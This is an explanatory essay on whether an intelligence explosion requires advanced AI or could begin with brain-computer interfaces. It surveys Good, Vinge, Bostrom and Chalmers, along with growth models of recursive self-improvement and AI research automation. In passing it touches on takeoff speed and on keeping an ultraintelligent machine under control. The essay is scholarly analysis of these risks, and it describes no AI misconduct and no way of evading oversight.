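# Does an Intelligence Explosion Require Advanced AI, or Could Brain-Computer Interfaces Start One?

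## What is an intelligence explosion, and what could start one?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which intelligent systems build more intelligent successors, which then do the same, at an increasing pace. Most writers on the subject assume that artificial intelligence (AI) would start it, since an AI system consists of software and hardware that engineers or other AI systems can examine and improve. Others have proposed that it could start with networks of people and computers, biologically enhanced people, or brains with a direct electronic link to a computer. Writers also disagree about how much acceleration counts as an explosion.

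### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than any human engineer, and Good inferred that it could design machines better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, which would be an even better designer. The philosopher Toby Ord observed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left this repetition implicit, though Good's introduction predicts that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far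 behind. People would then never need to invent anything else, he argued, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The definition is stricter than the argument needs, because it covers every intellectual activity and the argument depends only on machine design. An earlier version, in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), required only a machine "good enough" for people to put it to work on designing a better one. The capability threshold is the point at which a system is good enough to start an explosion. Good thought the gap between ordinary human ability and ultraintelligence was small. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine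 could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he gave no calculation to support this estimate.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. Even if each machine can design a better one, nothing follows about how much better. Suppose that the first successor gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on by halves. Every machine in the series outdoes its designer, just as Good supposed, and the total gain never reaches 20 points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the general point against Good: no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some scarce input holds up the loop. (Recursive self-improvement means AI contributing to the design of better AI, round after round, with or without human help.)

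In *SRG 4*, a session of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant applied Good's argument to people. The participant reasoned that an ultraintelligent person would surpass everyone else at every intellectual activity, including improving people, so an explosion of human intelligence should follow. Another participant replied that a wasp far cleverer than all other wasps might still be unable to build a simple computing machine, let alone a greater intelligence. That reply has some force against Good's original argument too, but the case of machines is easier in one respect. Human engineers would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so any better designer could design one too, whereas nobody has ever designed a human brain.

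Until an ultraintelligent machine existed, Good expected people and machines to achieve the best intellectual feats by working in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship. The machine would supply speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and the person would supply imagination. He regarded this as a stage on the way to an ultraintelligent machine, and thought that impressive results from such partnerships by about 1980 would attract large grants for further development.

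### Vinge's four routes and Bostrom's five paths

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge went further and treated a merger of people with computers as a possible starting point in its own right. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), which he first presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
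- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities.
- Interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biological science finds means to improve the natural human intellect.

All but the biological route depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

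Vinge used "technological singularity" for the transition he expected once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching some "singularity" in human history. Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary technical progress, which Vinge did not think was enough for a singularity, however fast. Without superhuman intellect, he wrote, the result would be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb.

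Vinge argued that more intelligent minds invent faster. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind above the human level would bring another such speedup, and it could invent still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. Vinge also thought the process might fail if nobody managed to automate the design work behind better hardware. Performance would then level off, and runaway growth in intelligence would never begin, though people would have some very powerful machines and might look back on the period as a golden age.

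Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes five paths to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *SRG 4* lists them as AI, whole brain emulation (running a detailed software copy of a particular brain on a computer), enhancement of biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom thought that having several paths made superintelligence more likely to arrive eventually, although he considered brain-computer interfaces an unlikely path.

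A path to superintelligence does not necessarily start an intelligence explosion. For example, parents might use genetic selection to raise one exceptionally intelligent generation, but that generation might be able to do little to make the next one even more intelligent.

### How much acceleration counts

Two papers from September 2026 use three different standards between them for what counts as an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is written for policymakers and has more than twenty authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, build mathematical models.

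| Standard | What has to happen | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | AI speeds up AI progress so much that advances worth years arrive within months or less | Chan and colleagues, as their meaning of "intelligence explosion" |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power for training | Cunningham and colleagues, as the condition they try to test |
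| Infinity in finite time | AI capability rises past every finite level before some fixed date | Cunningham and colleagues, as their meaning of "intelligence explosion" |

If AI progress sped up by one per cent a decade with no added researchers or computers, the acceleration would be self-sustaining, but hardly anyone would call it an explosion. Chan and colleagues therefore require both self-sustaining acceleration and a dramatic speed-up for an explosion driven by software alone. Progress at ten times the present pace, which would fit a year's worth into about five weeks, would satisfy them even if the pace later levelled off.

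Some equations for growth reach infinity in finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, which is different from the historical transition Vinge meant by the word. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Researchers who use such models believe that some limit will intervene, and claim only that the curve may fit a substantial part of the growth. Ord also describes growth that eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date. The strictest definition of an explosion, which requires reaching infinity in finite time, would exclude such growth, and that is a good reason not to adopt it for everyday use.

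Here, "intelligence explosion" means a feedback process in which systems that improve intelligence become better at improving it, so that progress accelerates sharply, roughly enough to compress years of progress into months or less. This definition deliberately leaves out AI. Both papers define their terms by progress in AI, which would mean that people with brain implants could not start an explosion by improving one another, whatever they achieved. Chan and colleagues mention such devices only in a note, as something that AI might help develop.

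### What a brain-computer interface is

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both, without going through the muscles or senses. Keyboards and display glasses are not BCIs, because they work through the fingers and the eyes.

Reading brain activity works because nerve cells communicate by brief electrical pulses. Electrodes pick up the changes in voltage, and a program called a decoder turns them into an output such as cursor movement. The decoder first has to learn which patterns go with which intentions, typically while the user attempts or imagines a series of known movements. It can then recover the kinds of intentions it has learned, but not thoughts in general.

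A device that writes to the brain delivers a small current that makes nearby nerve cells fire or changes how they fire. Doctors use deep brain stimulation to relieve Parkinson's disease. *SRG 4* lists this among the applications working in 2014, along with communication for locked-in patients (people who are conscious but almost completely paralysed) and the control of robot arms. A device meant to add knowledge or reasoning ability would have to convey facts or ideas, which stimulation to steady a tremor does not have to do.

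Designers can place the hardware outside the head or inside it. Electrodes on the scalp require no surgery, but the skull and scalp blur the signal, and each electrode records the summed activity of a very large number of cells. Electrodes implanted on the brain's surface or within its tissue can record from small groups of cells or even single ones. However, implanting them requires surgery, which carries a risk of bleeding and infection, and the recording may degrade as the tissue reacts. The same trade-off applies to writing signals into the brain, since magnetic pulses can stimulate it through the skull, but less precisely than an electrode beside the target.

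Vinge's category of intimate interfaces was wider than this. Most of his examples involved no contact with the brain, including joint human and computer teams at chess tournaments, software for group work, and the Internet. He called the approach intelligence amplification, meaning raising human intellectual ability by technical means, and thought it was probably an easier route than AI. He was more guarded about direct links to the brain. He estimated that even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients, and that a connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million. But the optic nerve connection would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes, and adding a fast new channel to the brain's existing ones would be much harder still.

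### Three tests for a candidate

The gap in Good's argument suggests three questions about any candidate, whether it is a program or a person with an implant. Can it improve the thing that makes it intelligent? Does each improvement help enough with the next? How long does each round of improvement take? For comparison, people have used computer chips to help develop better chips for decades without causing an intelligence explosion.

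A chess program can beat every human player without being able to improve its own design, because playing chess does not involve writing chess programs. Chips come closer to improving themselves. Engineers run their design tools on existing chips, as Chan and colleagues point out, so better chips make for better tools. But people have done most of the thinking, and faster chips don't improve their brains. With a BCI, it matters whether the person can improve the brain, the implant or only the connected computer. Enhanced people might also improve machines instead of themselves, starting an explosion that the machines would continue. Bostrom argued in The Conversation that human cognitive enhancement would hasten the day when machines overtake people, because smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science.

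Self-improvement achieves little if each round brings smaller gains. Researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, and Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Each improvement must therefore make the system enough better at research to outpace the rising difficulty, a condition that growth models express as a number. It must also address whatever limits further progress. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI systems might become very good at certain kinds of optimisation but remain poor at other kinds of research that the loop depends on. Similarly, an implant that gave its user perfect recall would contribute little if a shortage of good ideas or surgeons was holding back better implants.

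The generation time is how long one full round takes, from an improved system to its improved successor. It varies enormously between candidates. Developers can use better AI software for research almost at once, according to Chan and colleagues, while better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Even for software, training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Ten rounds would take two and a half years at three months each, but a century at ten years each. Ord shows that a process with a fixed generation time can never reach infinity in finite time, however quickly the improvements grow, because the length of the rounds would have to shrink towards zero. Compressing years of progress into months is a weaker requirement, and a slow loop could meet it if a single round increased research ability enough. For people with implants,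 a round includes developing the device, testing it for safety, operating on the recipients and waiting while they learn to use it.

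## What makes improvement feed on itself?

Growth models quantify how much each improvement helps with the next and show whether that is enough for improvement to feed on itself. They apply to any system that contributes to its own improvement, including a human population. The simplest is a single short equation.

### Growth below, at and above one

Let A be the level of some technology or ability. The equation gives the rate at which A grows:

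dA/dt = k × A^p

The number k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p says how strongly the present level of A affects further growth. (Ord writes r for this exponent, but other researchers use r for the returns to research effort, which is a different number.)

When p is one, A grows exponentially, so it rises by the same percentage every year and always takes the same time to double. When p is below one, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is zero, for example, the growth rate doesn't depend on A's current level, and A rises in a straight line. When p is above one, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period and A becomes infinite at a definite date. In the table, A starts at 1 and k is one per year.

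| Exponent p | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | If the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months | Each doubling takes 41 per cent longer |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | Growth stays exponential |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | A becomes infinite after 12 months |

The human population may have grown with an exponent above one for a long stretch of history. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an exponent of two. In Kremer's model, more people produced more ideas, and better technology supported more people. The growth rate has fallen since the 1960s, so the equation no longer fits.

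### The standard model of research

The economist Charles Jones proposed a more detailed equation in 1995, and most recent models of AI progress start from it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for duplicated effort and the difficulty of coordinating larger teams. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 per cent. The number β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is one, the percentage growth rate from a fixed number of researchers halves every time the technology doubles.

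With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. Since β is positive, the exponent is below one, and each doubling of A takes longer than the last. Jones argued that real technology had grown steadily because it allowed the population to increase exponentially, and the larger workforce made up for the rising difficulty of research.

In the model, technology grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce in the long run. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r, which is also the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 0.5 and the research workforce grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year.

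The result changes if AI systems do all the research. Let A now stand for the computational efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it can do with a given amount of computing power. Research labour is then the computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency:

L = C × A

Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this expression for L into Jones's equation gives:

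dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent is now 1 + λ − β, which is above one whenever λ is larger than β, the same condition that puts r above one. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent would be 0.6 and progress would slow down. With automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips, the exponent would be 1.2, r would be 1.5, and progress would speed up. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but the automated workforce grows as the technology improves. If β were 0.9 instead, the exponent would be 0.7 and r about 0.67, so even automated research would slow down.

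*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives a more general version of this result. Models of this type usually produce explosive growth once labour is "accumulable", meaning that reinvested output can increase the supply of workers. A company can do this with AI workers by spending its profits on chips to run more of them, but it cannot manufacture experienced engineers. The paper treats the result as fairly strong evidence because the same models explain past economic growth reasonably well, though it acknowledges that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get. However, that past growth involved human workforces, and an automated workforce could become far larger.

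### An example on each side of the line

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simplified example to show when software progress speeds up. One AI system runs on a fixed stock of hardware and writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two systems, each still writing one paper a month. Whether progress then speeds up depends only on how many papers the next doubling takes.

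| Doubling | Systems at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes three times as many | Time | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the work grows faster than the workforce, which only doubles, and progress slows. In this case r is about 0.63. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, r is about 1.7 and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The doubling times then add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. The threshold between the two cases is twice as many papers each time, which would make every doubling take two months.

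In this example, AI progress can withstand a large increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas because doubling the systems' efficiency doubles the workforce. If an improvement helped research less, a smaller increase in difficulty would be enough to slow progress. Suppose a brain implant twice as good as its predecessor made the same number of users 10 per cent more productive at designing implants. Progress would then slow if the next doubling took over 10 per cent more work than the last.

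Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below one, provided it starts fast enough. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and AI software first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r were three, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Estimates of r in fields related to AI range from below one to above one. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts disagree about whether software progress alone could cause an intelligence explosion mainly because the available studies rely on flawed data and models.

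### Several loops and their weak links

Real AI research has more steps than this. Cunningham and colleagues draw the steps as a network and measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the sum of the loops' strengths is the total exponent on A. Progress accelerates when this total is above one.

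In the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, existing technology contributes 0.6 to the exponent directly and the growing AI workforce contributes another 0.6. If a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the capability of AI researchers by only half a per cent, the workforce's contribution falls to 0.3, the total falls to 0.9, and the acceleration disappears. Elasticities can also change as research advances. Cunningham and colleagues say that a shortage of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could later weaken a loop that had been strong enough to produce acceleration.

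Additional feedback loops can help progress accelerate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors at once. Progress in one sector raises productivity in the others, and higher economic output funds more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a feedback loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

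The economist Phil Trammell questions an assumption that he thinks all these models share. In Jones's equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. If λ is 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers make progress a million times faster. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI research also has steps that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten a single long experiment, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's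 work.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise this ceiling. If it rises as fast as the research workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He argues that an r above one isn't enough to establish this, though an r below one still rules out an explosion driven by software on a fixed stock of hardware.

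### The length of each round

Trammell's ceiling limits how much work researchers can usefully do side by side. Ord addresses a related problem. The usual equations leave out how long each round of improvement takes. They are continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately speeds up the next one, but an AI system has to exist before it can help design its successor.

Ord compares this with the howl that a microphone makes near a loudspeaker. The amplified sound has to travel back to the microphone before the system can amplify it again. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a smooth curve to describe the rise well. Rounds of AI improvement vary much more in length. An AI system can revise the prompts and tools around it in seconds, but a better training process takes months to develop, and a successor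 to the current technology for printing advanced chips could take decades.

Suppose that every round adds A² to A and takes one year. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches 3,263,442 after five years. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, but the version with rounds never does, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same would be true if the gains were even larger, or if the rounds were shorter but still had some minimum length.

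In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process whose rounds do shrink towards zero length. He based it on Moore's law, the long-running trend of exponential improvement in computer chips. Suppose AI systems do all the work needed to double computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so the model goes through infinitely many doublings in that time.

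Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that a singularity doesn't require the machines to improve this quickly. If the machines doing the nth round are n times as fast as the first, the rounds last two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on. These intervals get shorter, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the machines are n² times as fast, the intervals add up to about 3.3 years, so there is a singularity. Moravec found the exact dividing line, which is a speed-up that grows only slightly faster than n.

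Neither model is a realistic forecast, because keeping Moore's law going is increasingly expensive and new chips take time to manufacture. Software might come closer to Solomonoff's pattern because, as Eth and Davidson point out, more efficient algorithms could also shorten training. Ord expects training time to stop falling at some minimum.

### Ord's theorem

Ord combines these points in a theorem about growth that happens in rounds. A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if it meets two conditions:

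- **The Zeno condition:** the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- **The boundlessness condition:** A would pass every finite level if the rounds continued for ever.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen by any date, so A stays finite, and if the second fails, A stays below some limit even after infinitely many rounds. Exceeding one condition therefore can't make up for missing the other. When both hold, infinitely many rounds happen before a certain date and carry A past every finite level. The gains don't need to grow, since adding one unit per round is enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough.

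Two of Ord's examples show how sharp the distinction is. In one, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A never reaches infinity, because the lengths of the rounds add up to an unlimited total. In the other, the nth round is only slightly shorter, at 1/n^1.01 years, and adds just 1/n to A, but A reaches infinity after about 101 years.

For most of that century, however, the growth that never becomes infinite is much faster. Starting from 1, it reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years, while the growth that does become infinite has added only about 69 to A after fifty years. So the theorem is a good test of whether a model contains a singularity, but a poor guide to how suddenly the world would change. The theorem also makes the six-year singularity in the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues hard to take literally, because the time each round of research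 takes would have to shrink to zero.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the simple equation with A^p, every curve that outpaces exponential growth also reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a result of using powers of A, and that other rules allow something in between. One of them is:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

If A starts at 10 and time is in years, A reaches about 500 after one year, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A never becomes infinite. Ord suggests that such a rule could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution increases with the logarithm of the total, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also preferred this form of growth, since he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

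Ord concedes that with continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite occupies only a narrow range, and duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push a system out of it. In a model with rounds, such growth is the normal result. It occurs whenever the gains per round grow more than proportionally with A and the rounds cannot shrink all the way to zero. The case in which A reaches 3,263,442 is one example.

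It is hard to tell from data whether growth is heading for a singularity or is only faster than exponential. If an AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but the pattern could continue for ever without a singularity. Falling doubling times don't prove that a singularity is coming either, because larger gains per round shorten the doubling time even if the rounds stay the same length. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. An r above one is still some evidence for an explosion. He recommends tracking generation times as well, and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report them.

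He thinks each round of improvement probably has a minimum length, and describes the explosion that would result. Human researchers produce exponential growth at first. AI systems then shorten the rounds, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate, assuming that each round improves A by a constant percentage. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a limit on hardware, algorithms, training data or intelligence itself. The same pattern could apply to enhanced people, but the minimum length of their rounds would probably be much longer.

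### Efficiency is not intelligence

In the standard model, A is the efficiency of AI software, so an explosion in A means an enormous number of AI researchers who are no more intelligent than the first. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, takes the hypothesis to be about growth in the general intelligence of artificial agents, so a labour explosion falls short of it.

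Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and would do so whenever that worked better. This is reasonable if the extra researchers are useful. But a larger workforce of the same ability runs into Trammell's ceiling, so the model could overestimate progress if coordination proved difficult. Trammell lists more intelligent individual systems as a separate way for automation to speed up research.

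Intelligence is difficult to model directly because there is no agreed scale for it, and the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A logarithmic scale can hide faster-than-exponential growth, but not a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm.

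Other changes of scale can remove an infinity. Ord points out that some measures of ability could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, if a system's reliability on some set of tasks rose to 100 per cent, the average time it works before making a mistake would become infinite, but it could still be worse than people at everything outside that set.

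## Does AI have to reach a particular level first?

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would begin with a machine that designs machines better than any person can. Some later writers define the threshold by how much AI research has passed from people to AI systems, and others by how strongly each improvement helps with the next. A process can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others, so an argument for one does not establish another.

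### Ability, automation and feedback

*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses a standard of ability much like Good's, placing the critical point where AI systems become better than top human engineers at improving their own capabilities. But AI could pass this point without causing an explosion, as in the earlier example where each machine is better than its designer but each gain is half the previous one.

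Automation of AI research is a matter of degree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, most from leading AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a gradual progression in which AI tools first speed up human researchers, then AI systems handle parts of a project under human direction, and eventually they carry out whole research cycles on their own. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI ever faster, until the process is "self-sustaining and no longer requires human intervention".

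That definition combines two things that can happen separately. In the earlier example with β at 0.9, AI systems do all the research, yet progress slows down. A loop can also exist long before people stop contributing to it. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" even for cases where people still do almost all the work.

The feedback threshold, the line at one in the growth models, depends on the whole process, including how quickly ideas get harder to find, and doesn't correspond to any fixed level of intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) pointed out in *The Singularity* that the climb to superintelligence could in principle start with a system far below human level, if it could improve itself or design something better. He mentioned biological evolution as a possible indirect example, since less intelligent animals eventually gave rise to people. However, he thought humans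 were the clearest case of a system able to start the process, and that it was not obvious that anything less intelligent could.

### The nuclear pile

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a sharp threshold in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) by comparing self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor. He wrote the essay during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another split. If it is 0.9994, then 10,000 splits lead to 9,994 more, and the chain reaction dies out. If it is 1.0006, they lead to 10,006, and the reaction grows.

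In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that the factor would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with the 57th layer in place, the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing control rod a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the final pull it kept rising, as Fermi had predicted, and doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The factor had reached 1.0006. Someone who watched the pile grow without knowing the theory would have had no reason to expect the last layer to behave differently from the others.

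Yudkowsky thought AI progress could change character in a similar way, and he expected a break in the trend when AI systems became able to work on AI theory themselves. The pile illustrates a feedback threshold well, but it doesn't show what ability or how much automation would take AI past one.

Yudkowsky called the analogy between a nuclear pile and self-improving AI "inexact". The same reaction repeats many times in a pile, but programmers cannot apply the same improvement to the same code twice, so every gain needs a new idea. He suggested averaging over many improvements to get an overall multiplication factor for AI. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the returns from reinvesting intelligence as an open question.

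A reader of the 2008 essay objected that Fermi had a theory precise enough to predict the critical layer, while Yudkowsky was only warning that somebody else's forecast might be wrong. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that nobody can model AI nearly as well as Fermi modelled the pile, but concludes that people should be more careful with a process whose threshold they can't locate. It also answers the objection that every such process runs into a limit by pointing out that bullets have a maximum speed and still pierce skin. This is a fair reply to the idea that a limit guarantees safety, though it doesn't show that AI's factor will ever exceed one.

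Even in the pile, crossing the threshold did not cause an immediate explosion. The reaction doubled every two minutes, so Fermi had time to watch the instruments and stop it. According to the same supplement, a factor about 0.65 per cent higher would have been enough to make the pile explode. The reaction's pace therefore depended on how far past the threshold the pile went.

### From apes to humans

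Another argument for a sudden jump comes from human evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains are biologically very similar, and the two lines separated just a few million years ago, but only humans developed science and technology. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* summarises the inference that Yudkowsky and others draw from this, which is that there may be some "secret sauce" of intelligence, and whatever acquires it can advance very quickly.

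Yudkowsky's own guess was that one improvement led to another. Modelling other minds helped our ancestors model their own minds better, which made language possible. Language led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He saw a similar pattern in farming, which led to regular trade, debt records and then writing. A steady search can therefore produce sudden progress if each discovery happens to put another within reach. He admitted that he was guessing, and that human evolution is a sample of one.

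In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the comparison some weight but thought it overlooked what evolution was selecting for. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises his argument that evolution favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce in its present environment, which may not be greater intelligence. An ability can therefore stay undeveloped for a very long time and then improve rapidly once it becomes useful. AI developers work on useful abilities all the time, so those abilities should improve more gradually.

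This is a good reply as long as developers can recognise the ability that matters. If they trained systems to do well on short tests, and that ability showed only in long research projects, they might neglect it much as evolution did. But even a sudden jump in ability would not be an intelligence explosion. Early humans did not become intelligent by redesigning their own brains, so their evolution is weak evidence about what happens when a system can redesign itself.

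### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers broke Good's reasoning into premises that critics can challenge one at a time. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument goes from AI to AI+, then to AI++.

The step to AI+ assumes that people will create AI by an *extendible method*, meaning one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning seem to qualify, because programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but it doesn't qualify, because parents can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software may not qualify either. Beyond a certain point, making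 the copy more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent, although researchers might run it faster or modify it.

The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a designer with an ability of 100 can build a successor with 110. If the thesis holds, that successor can build one with 121, the next can build one with about 133, and the 49th successor has more than a hundred times the original ability. The thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, over enough steps.

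The argument also doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. An explosion could start with programming ability, if better programmers could write programs that were better at programming. Whether other capacities also exploded would depend on how closely they were tied to programming ability. Chalmers thought the capacity to do science was more likely to do so than the capacity to be happy.

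He regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but replied that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. He noted that Alan Turing helped create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. However, Turing did not design anything more intelligent than himself. The example shows that ability matters to invention, but not that every gain in intelligence produces a proportionate gain in the next system.

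The proportionality thesis also leaves open how long each round takes. Chalmers expected later rounds to be faster because machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain. He thought that if an explosion didn't happen, the most likely reason would be that people or machines decided not to continue.

### What Chalmers says about enhanced brains

Chalmers applied the argument to humans as well as computers. He wrote that people might raise their intelligence through genetics, drugs, surgery, education, brain implants or ever better external tools. He counted a mind with non-biological parts as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would be AI+. This is partly a choice of labels, but he also claimed that an enhanced person might find further enhancements that nobody else could, and so begin a series of ever more intelligent people.

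He doubted that such a series would get very far while it still relied on the brain. Biological processing is probably limited in speed, and the brain's structure may limit what it can think. He suspected that enhancement would be "at best a first stage", and that people would then either replace the biological core or design new systems. In his view, an explosion could start without a separate AI but would probably need one to finish.

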